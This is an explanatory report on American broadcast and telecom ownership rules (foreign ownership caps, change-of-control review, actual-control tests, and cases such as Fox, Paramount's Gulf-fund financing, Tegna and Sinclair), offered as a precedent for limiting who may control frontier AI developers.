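# Broadcast and media ownership rules as models for restricting who may control frontier AI

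## What do media ownership rules restrict, and why were they made?

Media ownership rules limit who may own or control a broadcaster or telecommunications carrier. They differ from content rules, which govern what a station may air, and from ordinary merger law, which applies to companies in any industry. In the United States, Congress writes the statutes, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applies them and adds its own rules. The oldest American rules date from 1912, before regular broadcasting existed. American law has long restricted foreign ownership in communications and several other infrastructure industries, including banking, transport and energy.

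A similar question now arises about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models or ones close to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Whoever controls such a company can decide what it builds and who may use it. *Quasi-Sovereign Corporate Power* (2026), a paper on firms that control critical technologies, describes how states remain formally sovereign while their capacity to act depends more and more on a few private firms whose satellite networks, chip foundries, cloud platforms and software they cannot easily replace. If AI models become as hard to replace, a takeover of their developer will matter to more people than its shareholders. The media rules do not apply to AI developers, which need no broadcast license to train a model, but they are relevant as a precedent with a century of cases to study.

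### Licenses, shares and control

Most of the American rules depend on a license, which is government permission to use radio spectrum or run a telecom service. *The Radio Act of 1927* provided for the use of radio channels "but not the ownership thereof", and limited licenses to three years for broadcasting stations and five for all others. Applicants had to waive any claim to a frequency based on earlier use, and licensees could not transfer a license without the regulator's written consent. Someone who bought a station's equipment and buildings therefore still needed that consent to take over its license and broadcast. This gives the regulator a say in what would otherwise be a private sale. Courts have accepted much broadcast regulation on the ground that spectrum is scarce.

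The license holder is usually a company, so the rules have to define what counts as owning a company. An ordinary share carries a claim on the company's value (equity) and a vote on how the company is run, but a company can issue shares that separate the two. The Fox television stations are the standard example. *The Little Network That Could*, a 1995 law review article, recounts how the Australian publisher Rupert Murdoch set out in 1985 to buy seven American stations for more than two billion dollars, and became a US citizen to do so. When opponents challenged Fox's ownership in 1994, its lawyers replied that News Corporation, based in Sydney, held about 99% of the equity in the stations' parent company. Murdoch's own stock carried 76% of the votes and News Corporation had the other 24%, so an American controlled a company whose equity was almost entirely Australian.

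The rules also cover actual control, which means deciding in practice what a company does, with or without the majority of votes that gives legal control. A lender or a manager under contract may have actual control without legal control. In *Telemundo v. FCC*, a 1986 case that *The Little Network That Could* summarizes, rivals objected to the sale of two defunct Puerto Rican stations to a company that they argued foreigners would run, regardless of who held its shares. FCC staff found that foreigners held too much stock and that Venezuelans controlled the company. To win approval, the buyer had to cut the foreign holding below 25% and also cancel the management contracts in question, and it hired Americans to provide the same services. The FCC then approved the sale, and the appeals court upheld the approval.

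### Four instruments

The foreign ownership cap is the bluntest of these rules. Under Section 310 of the Communications Act, as the FCC summarizes it, foreigners may hold no more than 20% of the stock of a company that itself holds a broadcast or common carrier license (a common carrier sells transmission to all comers, as a telephone company does). The benchmark for an American parent company that controls the licensee is 25%, but the FCC may allow more. Because of the cap, Murdoch had to become an American citizen in 1985 before the purchase could go ahead.

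Domestic buyers also need approval for a change of control. In 1966 the conglomerate International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) agreed to merge with the American Broadcasting Company (ABC). Shareholders of both companies voted overwhelmingly in favor, according to the FCC's opinion on the merger, but the deal could not close until the FCC consented to the transfer of ABC's broadcast licenses. ABC had seventeen radio and television stations, according to *Corporate Acquisition of Broadcast Facilities*, a law review note on the case. The commission wrote to both presidents for details of how they planned to run the stations, and then ordered a hearing.

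Other rules limit how many outlets one owner may hold, regardless of nationality. In 1994 the limit was twelve television stations, and a stake of more than five percent of a station's voting stock counted toward it. A later rule, the national audience cap, barred an owner's stations from together reaching more than 39% of the national audience. The FCC (2026) has repealed that cap and will judge each large deal on its own facts. The vote took place on August 6, according to *FCC Formally Erases Congressionally-Mandated National TV Reach Cap* (Jacobson, 2026). Cross-ownership rules limit what one owner may hold within a single market, for instance by stopping a newspaper's owner from buying the local television station.

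In a security review, defense officials examine whether a buyer or a license transfer would endanger the country, and may block it or attach conditions. An early, informal case came in April 1919, before any statute on the subject, when Franklin D. Roosevelt, then acting Secretary of the Navy, wrote to General Electric about its plan to sell powerful radio transmitters to the British-controlled Marconi companies. The letter, quoted in *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963), asked the company to confer with the Navy Department "before reaching any final agreement". Roosevelt cited no legal power to stop the sale, but General Electric gave it up, and the episode shaped the law that followed.

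### From the Titanic to the Communications Act

Congress began licensing radio in August 1912, four months after the Titanic sank. Interference from amateur operators on the East Coast had delayed the relay of the ship's distress signal, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of the First Amendment, and the new law was mainly about interference. It also contained the first ownership rule, which allowed only citizens and companies incorporated in the United States or Puerto Rico to hold a license, according to the text reprinted in *Radio Laws of the United States* (Lewis, 1931). The rule did not restrict who owned a company's shares. *The Little Network That Could* recounts how two German nationals obtained a license for a station on Long Island in the name of an American corporation. After the country entered the First World War, the government seized the stations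 at Sayville and Tuckerton as enemy property, the magazine *Radio Broadcast* reported in 1922.

The larger foreign presence in American radio was British. By 1912 the only important American company still operating radio services was American Marconi, a subsidiary of the British Marconi company. Howeth (1963), in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*, describes a bill of 1916–17 that would have capped foreign stockholding in American radio companies and barred foreigners from serving as their officers. At a preliminary meeting, American Marconi's general manager objected to section after section but said nothing about the stock limit, because he did not want to disclose how much of the company foreigners owned. When the US Shipping Board demanded an affidavit that Americans held more than half the stock, the company could not supply one. The bill would also have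 expanded the Navy's own radio business, and the Navy later used the bill to seek a government monopoly. A House committee unanimously shelved the bill in January 1919.

The Navy could not get the statute it wanted, so it turned to persuasion. The British Marconi interests had offered General Electric just over three million dollars for 24 Alexanderson alternators, which transmitted long-distance signals, and wanted exclusive use of them. Howeth relates that two naval officers, Admiral Bullard and Commander Hooper, met General Electric's directors in New York in April 1919, appealed to their patriotism and cited President Wilson's interest. The directors dropped the sale. General Electric then bought the British parent's shares in American Marconi, whose owners sold partly because they expected Congress to legislate against foreign control. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed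 in October 1919. Its charter required every director and officer to be a US citizen and limited the stock that foreigners could hold and vote to 20%.

Howeth, a Navy captain writing the Navy's own history, largely shares its view of the danger. Reason's *How the Government Created RCA*, an article in a libertarian magazine, cites the historian Hugh Aitken, who judged the fears of Marconi and of British imperialism "if not baseless, at least exaggerated" because Britain's economy was weak, Marconi had lost its technical lead, and the company got on less well with its government than Americans supposed. According to White's *Big Business and Radio (1915-1922)*, shortwave transmitters with vacuum tubes also made the alternators at stake obsolete within a couple of years, so RCA built only about a fifth of the alternator facilities it had planned for its showcase station.

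The ownership terms lasted much longer. Section 12 of the 1927 Act denied licenses to foreigners, foreign governments and foreign companies. It also denied them to any American company that had a foreign officer or director, or in which foreigners could vote more than one-fifth of the stock, the same fraction as in RCA's charter. Section 12 closed the gap left in 1912 but left others, because the ownership test counted only votes and applied only to the company that held the license. Foreign investors could still own an American parent company whose American subsidiary held the license.

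The Communications Act of 1934, which also created the FCC, limits the stock that foreigners own "of record" as well as the stock they vote. It also limits foreign ownership of parent companies, with a higher threshold of one-quarter. By then, officials had grown suspicious of American multinationals too. In the early 1930s, ITT and United Fruit both applied for a radio license in Panama. Zajacz's *The Hegemon-Centric Corporation* finds that naval officials argued that expanding abroad exposed a company to pressure from its host governments. They worried most about ITT, an American firm that they thought might become loyal to whichever state was strongest. Her later book, *Reluctant power* (2019), traces the same doubt about whether companies headquartered in the United States were American enough.

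### Telegraphy, not propaganda

Zajácz (2004) concludes from archival research, in *Liberating American Communications*, that the foreign ownership rules of 1927 targeted wireless telegraphy as a weapon of war and were part of a Navy strategy to break Britain's supremacy in international communications. People usually associate the rules with propaganda, as a way to keep hostile powers from owning stations that broadcast to the American public. On Zajácz's reading, the 1927 Act covered two uses of radio in one statute, broadcasting and wireless telegraphy.

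The wording of the Act fits this account. One section allowed the regulator to attach the conditions of submarine cable licenses to stations that exchanged commercial messages with foreign countries. Another restricted combinations of radio and cable companies on routes abroad. Neither section had much to do with domestic broadcasting. Before the war, 99.9% of radio traffic was Morse code, according to an estimate by White that the Consumer Technology Association repeats. Nearly eighty years after 1934, broadcasters who petitioned the FCC to relax the rule gave the same sequence in an FCC filing. They said the first fear was that an enemy would disrupt ship and government communications in wartime, and that the fear of manipulated opinion came later. The broadcasters had an interest in making the rule look outdated, but Zajácz had reached her conclusion years earlier, using the Navy's side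 of the correspondence.

Her finding means that Congress designed the foreign ownership cap against a particular rival in a particular technology. The FCC was still applying that cap to a television network in the 1990s. Her finding explains only the foreign ownership section. Other sections of the Act plainly address broadcasting, including one that required stations to give rival political candidates equal opportunities. The finding also does not show that the later worry about propaganda was foolish.

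### Security, competition and plurality

Security is thus the oldest aim. Competition entered the statute in 1927, when Congress told the regulator to refuse a license to any company that a federal court had found guilty of monopolizing radio. Plurality means having enough separately controlled sources of news and opinion that no owner dominates public debate. This aim developed with broadcasting, and the limits on holding many outlets serve it most directly. Plurality differs from competition because three station groups can compete hard for advertising while all their owners support the same politician. American agencies also divide the work. *A History of Broadcast Regulations* (2018) assigns concentration and monopoly chiefly to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and licensing and ownership to the FCC.

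Keeping out foreign control can conflict with preventing monopoly. To keep radio out of British control, the US government encouraged RCA, a company with a virtual American monopoly in long-distance radio, whose shareholders came to include General Electric, Westinghouse and AT&T. By the 1930s RCA owned two of the four national radio networks. According to Reason, an antitrust suit in 1932 forced General Electric and Westinghouse to give up their RCA stock, and one of the networks became the independent ABC after further antitrust action in the 1940s.

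A rule made for one purpose can also serve another. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) challenged Fox's licenses under the foreign ownership cap, and NBC joined the challenge, but neither was chiefly worried about national security. The NAACP was concerned that minority buyers, already outbid by domestic investors, would have even less chance against foreign ones. NBC was a competitor losing viewers to Fox.

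### Two kinds of capture

Ownership rules can fail even where everyone obeys them. One way is media capture, in which media serve a government or a private interest instead of their audience. This can happen even when a station's owner is wholly domestic and has no other stations, if that owner depends on official favor. Another is regulatory capture, in which the regulator serves the firms it regulates, or the politicians above it, instead of the public.

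Congress took some precautions against both in 1927. No member of the new Federal Radio Commission could have a financial interest in the radio industry, and no more than three of the five could belong to one party. The Act also denied the commission any power to censor. But a commission that can refuse an owner can also favor one, and a broadcaster with a deal awaiting approval has reason to please whoever decides. A fixed limit, even if it is badly chosen, gives officials less to bargain with. The repeal of the 39% cap revived the worry about favoritism. *FCC Votes to Repeal National Broadcast Ownership Cap* (Cobb and Manfredi, 2026) reported that the FCC voted while the $6.2 billion merger of the station groups Nexstar and Tegna was still legally unresolved. One expert quoted in *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap* (Manfredi, 2026) said that case-by-case review would let the commission's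 chairman, Brendan Carr, shake down broadcasters.

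## How do foreign ownership caps work, and how much foreign money do they stop?

Large foreign investors nearly always buy into a license holder's American parent, where the FCC may allow foreign ownership above the 25% benchmark. The amount of foreign money the American cap stops therefore depends mainly on how often the FCC refuses permission.

### The text of Section 310

Section 310(a) of the Communications Act bars foreign governments and their representatives from holding any radio license. Section 310(b) covers only broadcasting, common carrier and some aviation radio licenses, but it also applies to private foreigners. According to the FCC's summary, foreign individuals and companies organized abroad may not hold these licenses themselves. Foreigners may own up to 20% of the stock of an American company that holds a license, under 310(b)(3), and up to 25% of the stock of its American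 parent, under 310(b)(4).

Read literally, the 25% clause allows a larger foreign stake unless the FCC finds a reason to refuse it. *Paramount Global Seeks Foreign Ownership Declaratory Ruling* (2026), an FCC public notice from April, reprints the clause, which bars a company from holding a license if foreigners own or vote more than one-fourth of its parent's stock and the FCC finds that "the public interest will be served by the refusal". For most of the Act's history, however, the FCC treated 25% as a near-ceiling in broadcasting and left broadcasters to show why they deserved an exception.

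The 20% clause has no such condition. In 2012 the FCC used a separate power to stop applying the clause to common carriers whose foreign investors hold shares through American companies that do not control the carrier. Broadcasters got no similar relief, but they lost little, because a broadcaster can place an American holding company above the license holder and raise foreign money there.

### Counting an indirect stake

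Foreign investors often hold their stakes through several companies, so the FCC calculates how much foreign ownership reaches the station's parent. It measures equity and votes separately, and a total above 25% on either requires approval. For equity, it multiplies the percentages at each link in the chain. It does the same for votes, except that a link of 50% or more, or one that carries actual control, counts as 100%.

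Suppose a foreign fund holds 40% of the equity and votes of company A, an American holding company. Company A holds 60% of company B, the American parent of a broadcast station.

- Equity: 40% × 60% = 24%
- Votes: 40% × 100% = 40%

The fund's equity is just under the benchmark and its votes are well over it, so B needs the FCC's approval. The two results differ because A's majority decides every vote at B, so A's shareholders have a say over all of B. In its notice on Paramount, the FCC cited section 1.5002 of its rules, which contains this method.

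Small changes to the chain produce very different totals. If A held 45% of B and did not control it, the fund's equity and voting interests would both be 18%, and its stake would not require a petition. If A were organized abroad, its entire 60% stake would count as foreign, because the statute lists foreign-organized companies alongside foreign individuals and governments.

Partnerships need another rule, since partners may have influence without formal votes. The FCC's *Review of Foreign Ownership Policies* (2026), the order adopted in January, distinguishes "insulated" partners, whose agreement keeps them from running the business, from uninsulated ones. For example, a foreign investor might own 5% of a partnership that holds 30% of a station's parent. If the investor is insulated, the FCC deems it to hold 5% of the partnership's votes, or 1.5% of the parent's. If it is uninsulated, the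 FCC deems it to hold the full 30%. The FCC describes these "deemed" votes as a measure of potential influence, not proof that an investor can decide anything.

A company that wants to exceed 25% files a petition for a declaratory ruling. It must name every foreign investor that would hold more than 5% of the parent (10% for certain institutional investors) and obtain specific approval for each. It may also request advance approval, which lets a named investor buy more later without a new petition.

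### From Fox to the 2026 order

The 1994 challenge to Fox's ownership forced the FCC to decide whether a company could comply with the foreign ownership cap on the basis of votes alone. News Corporation held 24% of the votes, just under the benchmark. In May 1995 the FCC made the test stricter by ruling that equity counted independently and would be measured by who had supplied the capital. This put News Corporation far over the benchmark. The FCC also found that Fox had not deliberately misled the agency when buying the stations, and invited the company to argue that its structure served the public interest anyway. In July the FCC accepted that argument and left the ownership unchanged, citing Murdoch's control, Fox's reliance on the original approval and the cost of restructuring.

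Few broadcasters tried to follow Fox. In November 2013, after an industry coalition petitioned for a change, the FCC announced that it would consider larger foreign stakes in broadcasters' parent companies case by case. The statute already allowed this, so the ruling mainly changed what investors expected. The FCC had already written a procedure for common carriers into its rules that April.

In 2016 the FCC extended the carriers' procedure to broadcasters, including specific and advance approval. It also changed how listed companies check their compliance, because they cannot establish every owner's nationality when their shares trade daily. In 2017 it let an Australian couple own all of a company with radio stations in Alaska and several other states. The 25% figure therefore no longer ruled out complete foreign ownership, at least for small stations and buyers from an allied country.

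The January 2026 order mostly wrote existing practice into the rules. It defines the parent as the first American company up the ownership chain that controls the license holder and holds no such license itself, because some petitioners had been measuring foreign ownership at a company higher up. It also limits advance approval to 49.99% for a foreign investor that is deemed to hold a large share of the votes but has no real control.

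The order's clearest loosening concerns accidental breaches. Listed companies that exceeded the limit through changes they could not have foreseen could already report the breach and seek approval without expecting a penalty, and the order extended that protection to private companies. The National Association of Broadcasters supported the extension but objected that companies' petitions for approval would have to justify foreign investors the FCC had already approved. According to the law firm alert *FCC Reforms Foreign Ownership Rules and Filing Processes*, the order took effect in May, 30 days after publication, although some of its rules had to wait for the White House budget office.

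### Gulf money in Paramount

Paramount's April 2026 petition tested the limits of an exception to the foreign ownership cap. Skydance, David Ellison's film company, had bought Paramount, including the CBS network and 28 television stations, for $8 billion in 2025. In February 2026 the combined company agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO and CNN, for $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion with debt. The Ellison family would keep control of the CBS stations, so Paramount did not apply for a change of control. The FCC had a formal role only because foreign investors were helping to pay for the deal.

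Three state funds had reportedly committed $24 billion. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund was to hold 15.1% of the equity, Abu Dhabi's L'imad 12.8% and the Qatar Investment Authority 10.6%, for a total of 38.5%. Other foreign investors brought expected foreign equity to 49.5%, according to TV Technology's *Paramount Will be 49.5% Foreign Owned After WBD Merger*. Some press accounts attributed the entire 49.5% to the three funds.

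All the funds' shares were Class B stock, which carries no votes. The Ellison family owned most of the voting stock, and RedBird Capital, an American investment firm, owned the rest. The FCC still treated each fund as if its share of the votes equaled its share of the equity when deciding which investors needed specific approval. Paramount had a stronger case on votes than Fox had in 1995, when News Corporation, a foreign company, held nearly all of Fox's equity and almost a quarter of its votes. But the funds belonged to governments, while News Corporation was a private publisher.

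Paramount asked the FCC to allow total foreign equity and votes of up to 100%, and to approve in advance an increase in each fund's stake to as much as 20%. Its critics often treated these two requests as one. Three funds at 20% each would hold 60%. Any foreign ownership above that would have to come from other investors, and any of them that reached the approval threshold would need the FCC's consent.

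The FCC's Media Bureau granted the petition on September 17, finding it "in the public interest to permit up to 100% indirect foreign equity interest" (quoted in Manfredi, 2026, *FCC Approves Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger Foreign Investment*). The bureau reasoned that more capital would help Paramount compete and invest in local news, which would strengthen broadcasting as a whole. David Brown, who signed the decision, accepted that the investors would "not be able to wield any influence, let alone control, over decisions" about the stations (quoted in Grantham-Philips, 2026, *FCC grants Paramount's indirect ownership request for Gulf funds in Warner Bros*).

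The approval requires Paramount to comply with an agreement with the Justice Department, which led a security review by executive agencies. The Vermont Association of Broadcasters' *This Week at the FCC* (2026), a digest by broadcast lawyers, reports that the agreement bars the funds from taking part in the company's management or seeing certain non-public information. Paramount must also monitor its foreign ownership, report any breach promptly, and return to the FCC before any foreigner acquires control.

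### The objections and Paramount's reply

Six Democratic senators had made the broadest case against the petition in May. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Letter to FCC on Paramount* (2026), they wrote that the FCC had never approved a sovereign wealth fund taking a significant stake in an American broadcaster. They added that earlier exceptions had gone only to investors from NATO countries, friendly neighbors or the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. The 2017 Australian purchase fits that description. The senators also cited the suppression of independent media in all three Gulf countries, and American intelligence's finding that the Saudi crown prince, who controls the Saudi fund, had ordered the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. They also pointed to Emirati investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business and Qatar's gift of a jet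 to the president.

One of the weaker legal objections came from the six senators, who argued that the Act prohibits ownership by a foreign government regardless of voting rights. Section 310(a) does prohibit a foreign government from holding a license, but 310(b)(4) counts a foreign government's stock in a parent company toward the one-fourth benchmark, which would make little sense if governments could own no such stock.

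In a second letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), Senators Booker, Schiff and Warren relied on the January order to argue that the FCC had to reject a request for 100%, because investors without actual control could receive advance approval only up to 49.99%. But the order's 49.99% limit applies to each investor separately. Paramount had asked for 20% per fund, and had requested the 100% total under a different rule.

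The three senators had a stronger case when they asked the FCC to publish the investment agreements, side letters, rights to information and any commercial deals between the funds and the company. An investor with no votes can still gain influence through such terms, and a count of shares would not reveal it. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, also called for publication of the investment agreements in a May statement released by the FCC.

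Gomez mainly objected that large investments bring influence even without votes. After the ruling she wrote that an investment on this scale "doesn't just buy equity, it secures influence over what gets said and made". She also said that the governments would indirectly control nearly all of the combined company, which overstates both their equity and their legal power.

Free Press, an advocacy group that campaigns against media concentration, urged the FCC to reject the petition, stressing in its formal comments that Paramount needed an exception because it had chosen to finance the purchase with money from foreign governments. The objection has some merit. The FCC justified the approval by Paramount's need for capital, but Grantham-Philips reported that the deal might still have gone ahead without the exception, with the Ellisons and RedBird paying more. If so, that also supports Paramount's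 case, since a company that can do without an investor has less reason to obey it.

Paramount replied that the funds would have no governance rights and that the Ellison family, all Americans, would keep control. According to *Foreign ownership petition in the public interest, Paramount tells US FCC* (Brown, 2026), the company said in its June filing that commenters generally wanted a review and had given no outright reasons for denial. This understated the opposition, since Free Press had asked for rejection and Representative Liccardo (2026) had urged the FCC to deny the petition because of its scale and the involvement of foreign states.

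*Paramount Deal Doesn't Trigger Foreign Ownership Concerns* (2026), a commentary supporting the deal, argued that only $25 billion of the $111 billion came from abroad and that the foreign investors would have no board seats. That comparison understates the foreign stake because the $111 billion includes debt. Foreign investors were to hold nearly half of the equity.

The critics also objected to the procedure. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, had called the merger a "good deal" in March, before Paramount filed its petition, and predicted quick approval. In 2024 he had objected when the FCC approved a transfer of radio stations without plans to "wall off the unvetted foreign interests". Gomez and the six senators wanted the full commission to vote on Paramount's petition. Staff decided it instead, which makes the decision harder to challenge because courts have generally refused to review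 an FCC action until the full commission has ruled. The Act sets no deadline for the commission to review its staff's decisions, as the Supreme Court confirmed in October in an unrelated dispute over political advertising.

### The merger closes

Twelve states had sued to block the merger on antitrust grounds, and their case delayed it longer than the foreign ownership petition did. They settled in September. Paramount promised to release at least 30 films a year, to negotiate cable fees for the two companies separately, and to create an independent editorial board for CBS News and CNN, according to MediaPost's *States Settle With Paramount Over Warner Bros. Merger* (2026). Gomez objected that the settlement did nothing about the foreign stakes.

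The companies completed the merger on October 6, 2026, and renamed the combined business Skydance. Critics doubt that the editorial board will change much, because Ellison will have ample say over its appointments (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*). The company has continued to draw on other investors, including Elon Musk, who put in $1 billion (Goswami, 2026, *Elon Musk makes $1 billion investment in Ellison’s Skydance*).

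While the petition was pending, it was unclear whether Tencent, a Chinese technology company that the Defense Department lists as linked to the Chinese military, would invest. Tencent had left the financing in 2025. In a statement published by the FCC, Gomez attributed its departure to the prospect of an inquiry by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks. In 2026, the press reported that Tencent was considering a return. Under the September ruling, a foreign investor with less than 5% would need no separate FCC approval, so the ownership cap alone would not keep out a Tencent stake that small.

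### What a waivable cap achieves

The cap still keeps foreign votes out of large broadcasters. Murdoch changed his citizenship to satisfy it, and the Gulf funds accepted shares without votes, so they cannot replace the chief executive or elect a friendlier board. The cap has done much less to limit the amount of foreign money. Foreigners supplied nearly all of Fox's equity, and the FCC has now given Skydance permission for the same.

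This means the separate limit on equity has little effect. In 1995 the FCC insisted that foreign equity counted even where an American held most of the votes. In 2026 its staff approved the foreign equity largely because the investors had no votes. If that reason is enough, any company can pass the equity test by issuing non-voting shares and filing a petition.

The Justice Department agreement can stop a fund from attending management meetings or reading confidential plans, but it cannot keep executives from avoiding stories that might offend an investor whose money they hope to raise again. This concern is more than theoretical, because Paramount sought the advance approvals so that the funds could buy more. However, the Ellisons are rich enough to replace the funds' money. No evidence has emerged in the two months since the merger that any of the three funds has influenced coverage, though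 such influence would be hard to detect because it could consist of stories that nobody proposed.

A cap that can be waived still forces disclosure. Paramount had to publish each fund's stake, answer objections and accept conditions it would not otherwise have faced. Such a cap may also deter investors who never apply, though nobody can count them. A fixed limit, such as the United Kingdom's 15% ceiling on foreign states' stakes in newspapers, would have stopped the combined Gulf holding or made it much smaller, but it would also have kept out money that may do no harm.

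The cap is still strict for applicants without good lawyers. In the week after the Paramount ruling, the same bureau dismissed a non-profit's application for a low-power radio station in Texas. Two of the non-profit's three directors were not American citizens, and it could not document its claim that the third had voting control. When it removed those two, it had fewer directors than Texas law requires.

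The cap also applies only where there is a license. CNN, a cable channel, needs no broadcast license, so the Gulf funds' stake in it came before the FCC only because the buyer already owned the CBS stations. A buyer with no stations could have used the same money to acquire CNN without filing a petition under Section 310. Gulf state funds have also bought stakes in AI developers, and Section 310 does not cover those stakes either.

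## How does a regulator decide that control has changed, and what can it demand?

Paramount's petition involved no change of control. When control of a licensed company does change, the new owners need the FCC's consent before the deal closes. The agency can demand documents and promises in return, or order a hearing that may end the deal. If the buyer has substantial foreign owners, a group of security agencies usually reviews the deal separately.

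### The two statutes

Section 310(d) of the Communications Act covers broadcast stations and other users of radio spectrum. It forbids the transfer of a license "in any manner, voluntarily or involuntarily, directly or indirectly", unless the FCC finds that the transfer will serve the public interest. It expressly includes a change in who controls the company that holds the license, so a buyer cannot avoid review by buying the company's shares instead of the license. It also covers involuntary transfers, such as those that follow a bankruptcy.

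The section also requires the FCC to treat the proposed buyer like an applicant for a new license. It bars the agency from considering whether some other buyer would serve the public better.

Section 214 covers telecom carriers, including those that use cables and need no spectrum. A carrier needs a certificate from the FCC before it builds, acquires or operates a line, according to OpenJurist's *47 USC 214*. The wording concerns lines, but the FCC also requires approval when someone acquires control of the carrier itself. In 2002 the FCC decided to treat the purchase of a carrier's assets as a transfer of control too, so the sale of a network and the sale of a company now follow the same procedure. A mobile phone company often needs approval under both sections because it uses spectrum and also sells service as a common carrier.

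Companies that close a deal without the FCC's consent risk a penalty. The agency advises license holders to check the rules for their service before they close any merger or reorganization.

### From application to decision

Standard General, an investment firm run by Soohyung Kim, agreed in 2022 to buy Tegna, which owned 64 television stations, for $5.4 billion. The bid went through nearly every stage of a regulatory review, and the FCC's *Hearing Designation Order* (2023) gives the dates.

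The buyer and seller first file applications that describe who will own what after the deal. Kim was to hold every vote in the company that would control Tegna. Outside investors, including funds linked to the investment firms Ares and Apollo, would buy non-voting preferred shares that paid a fixed return.

The FCC then gives public notice that it has accepted the applications. In this case, it gave notice on April 21, 2022. Under Section 309 of the Act, the agency must wait at least 30 days after the notice before approving a transfer. Reorganizations that leave ownership and control substantially unchanged are exempt.

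Opponents use this period to file petitions to deny. On June 22 two media unions filed one against the Tegna deal, and the advocacy group Common Cause joined the United Church of Christ's media office in filing another. They objected that the deal would raise cable prices and put local journalists out of work. The cable company Altice and two industry associations filed comments about prices. The applicants replied on July 7.

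FCC staff meanwhile asked the companies for documents that an ordinary Tegna shareholder could not have obtained. On June 3 they requested what the companies had given to the antitrust authorities, along with the companies' staffing plans and their strategy for negotiating with cable operators. A protective order let interested parties review the confidential material. In September the staff made a second request, which included presentations the companies had made to investors.

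The FCC applies a public-interest test, which lets it weigh more than competition. It first checks whether the deal would break a statute or an FCC rule. If not, it considers whether the deal could still frustrate the aims of the Communications Act, such as service to local communities. This is how local newsroom jobs became an issue in the Tegna review.

The applicants must satisfy the FCC that the transfer serves the public. Under Section 310(d), a deal cannot go ahead until the FCC makes that finding, so unanswered questions count against the buyer. The FCC's *Sinclair Broadcast Group, Inc. and Tribune Media Company* (2018), which sent another deal to a hearing, also placed the burden of proof there on the applicants, because they knew the facts best. In an antitrust case, by contrast, the government must generally go to court and prove that a merger would harm competition, and the merger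 can proceed if the government fails to prove it.

If the FCC finds that the deal serves the public interest, it approves it, with or without conditions. If it cannot make that finding, or if a "substantial and material question of fact" remains, Section 309 requires a hearing. Courts have set the threshold lower than that phrase suggests, at evidence that "arouses a sufficient doubt" about the public interest.

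Applicants usually try to settle such doubts by offering commitments, which an official can also use for political purposes. In December 2022 Standard General and its partners sent the FCC three letters in which they made promises about cable fees and local jobs, and addressed the concern that Standard General and Apollo might coordinate their stations after the deal. The FCC invited public comment on the letters and ordered a hearing two months later.

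### Actual control without a majority

These procedures apply only if control changes, and votes do not always show whether it has. For decades the FCC has used six factors from its 1963 decision *Intermountain Microwave* to identify actual control. The FCC's *Promoting Efficient Use of Spectrum Through Elimination of Barriers* (2003) lists them.

In a simple case, a local businesswoman owns all the shares in a company with a wireless license. A national carrier lends the company the money for a network and then operates the network under a management contract, while she keeps all the votes.

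| What the FCC examines | Facts in the example | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted use of facilities and equipment | The carrier owns the towers and limits her access to them | Carrier |
| Daily operations | The carrier's engineers run the network | Carrier |
| Policy decisions, including FCC filings | She decides which towns to serve and prepares the filings | Owner |
| Hiring, supervision and dismissal of staff | The carrier employs everyone | Carrier |
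| Payment of expenses and debts | The carrier pays the bills | Carrier |
| Receipt of revenue and profits | She gets a fixed fee and the carrier keeps the rest | Carrier |

The FCC would probably find that the carrier had taken control, and that the two companies should have applied for approval before the contract took effect. If she hired her own staff, paid the bills and kept the profits after interest, the carrier would look like an ordinary lender. The list does not assign weights to the factors, so the outcome is hard to predict when some suggest a change of control and others do not.

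Investors can protect themselves without taking control. In the late 1980s, FCC staff reviewed an agreement that bound Ellis Thompson, an applicant for a cellular license. According to a court opinion on Justia, the staff removed a clause that interfered with his ability to run the business. They kept a supermajority requirement because it limited his right to sell but not his daily decisions.

For broadcasters, the FCC uses a shorter test based on who sets policy on programming, personnel and finances. A station owner may hand daily operations to someone else if the owner still sets those policies. In 2019, FCC staff concluded that Apollo had actual control of Cox Media Group, another television company that took part in the Tegna transactions. When a deal is pending, the FCC instead tries to identify the "real party in interest" by asking whether someone other than the named buyer would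 be in charge.

The six factors come from the FCC, and Congress never wrote them into the Act. The agency relied on this in 2003 when it wanted companies to lease unused spectrum more freely. It decided that a license holder keeps control of leased spectrum if it handles all dealings with the FCC and makes sure the tenant obeys the rules, even if the tenant owns the equipment and runs the service. Under the 1963 factors, the same lease might have counted as an unapproved transfer. Control is therefore partly a matter of policy, and a regulator can bring many more transactions under review, or exempt them from it, without a change in the statute.

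### Sinclair and Tribune

Sinclair Broadcast Group was the country's largest television broadcaster, with 173 stations, when it agreed to buy Tribune Media for $3.9 billion. Tribune would have added 42 more, and the combined company would have reached 72% of American households, according to Brookings' *How far will the FCC pursue Sinclair Broadcasting's misrepresentations*. Sinclair filed its applications in June 2017 and amended them several times to meet the ownership limits, partly by proposing to sell stations.

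Three of those sales caused the trouble. Sinclair planned to sell WGN-TV in Chicago for about $60 million to a new company owned by Steve Fader, who had no experience in broadcasting. David Smith, a controlling shareholder of Sinclair, also had a controlling interest in the group of car dealerships that Fader ran. Sinclair would have sold advertising for the station, supplied it with services and held an option to buy it.

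Cunningham Broadcasting was to buy the other two stations, in Dallas and Houston, for about another $60 million. A Sinclair associate had recently bought Cunningham's voting shares for $400,000, which objectors called far below their market value. The children of Sinclair's controlling shareholders were beneficiaries of trusts that controlled Cunningham's non-voting shares, and Sinclair had apparently guaranteed $53.6 million of Cunningham's debt.

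In July 2018 the commissioners voted unanimously for a hearing. They found that the low prices, the financing and the long relationships raised a serious question about whether Sinclair would keep control of the stations and whether it had misled the FCC, but they had not concluded that the sales were shams. Sinclair withdrew the Fader and Cunningham applications on the day the commissioners adopted the order, but the deal still could not proceed. Multichannel News reported that the FCC told its staff to hold every other application in the transaction until the hearing resolved the matter.

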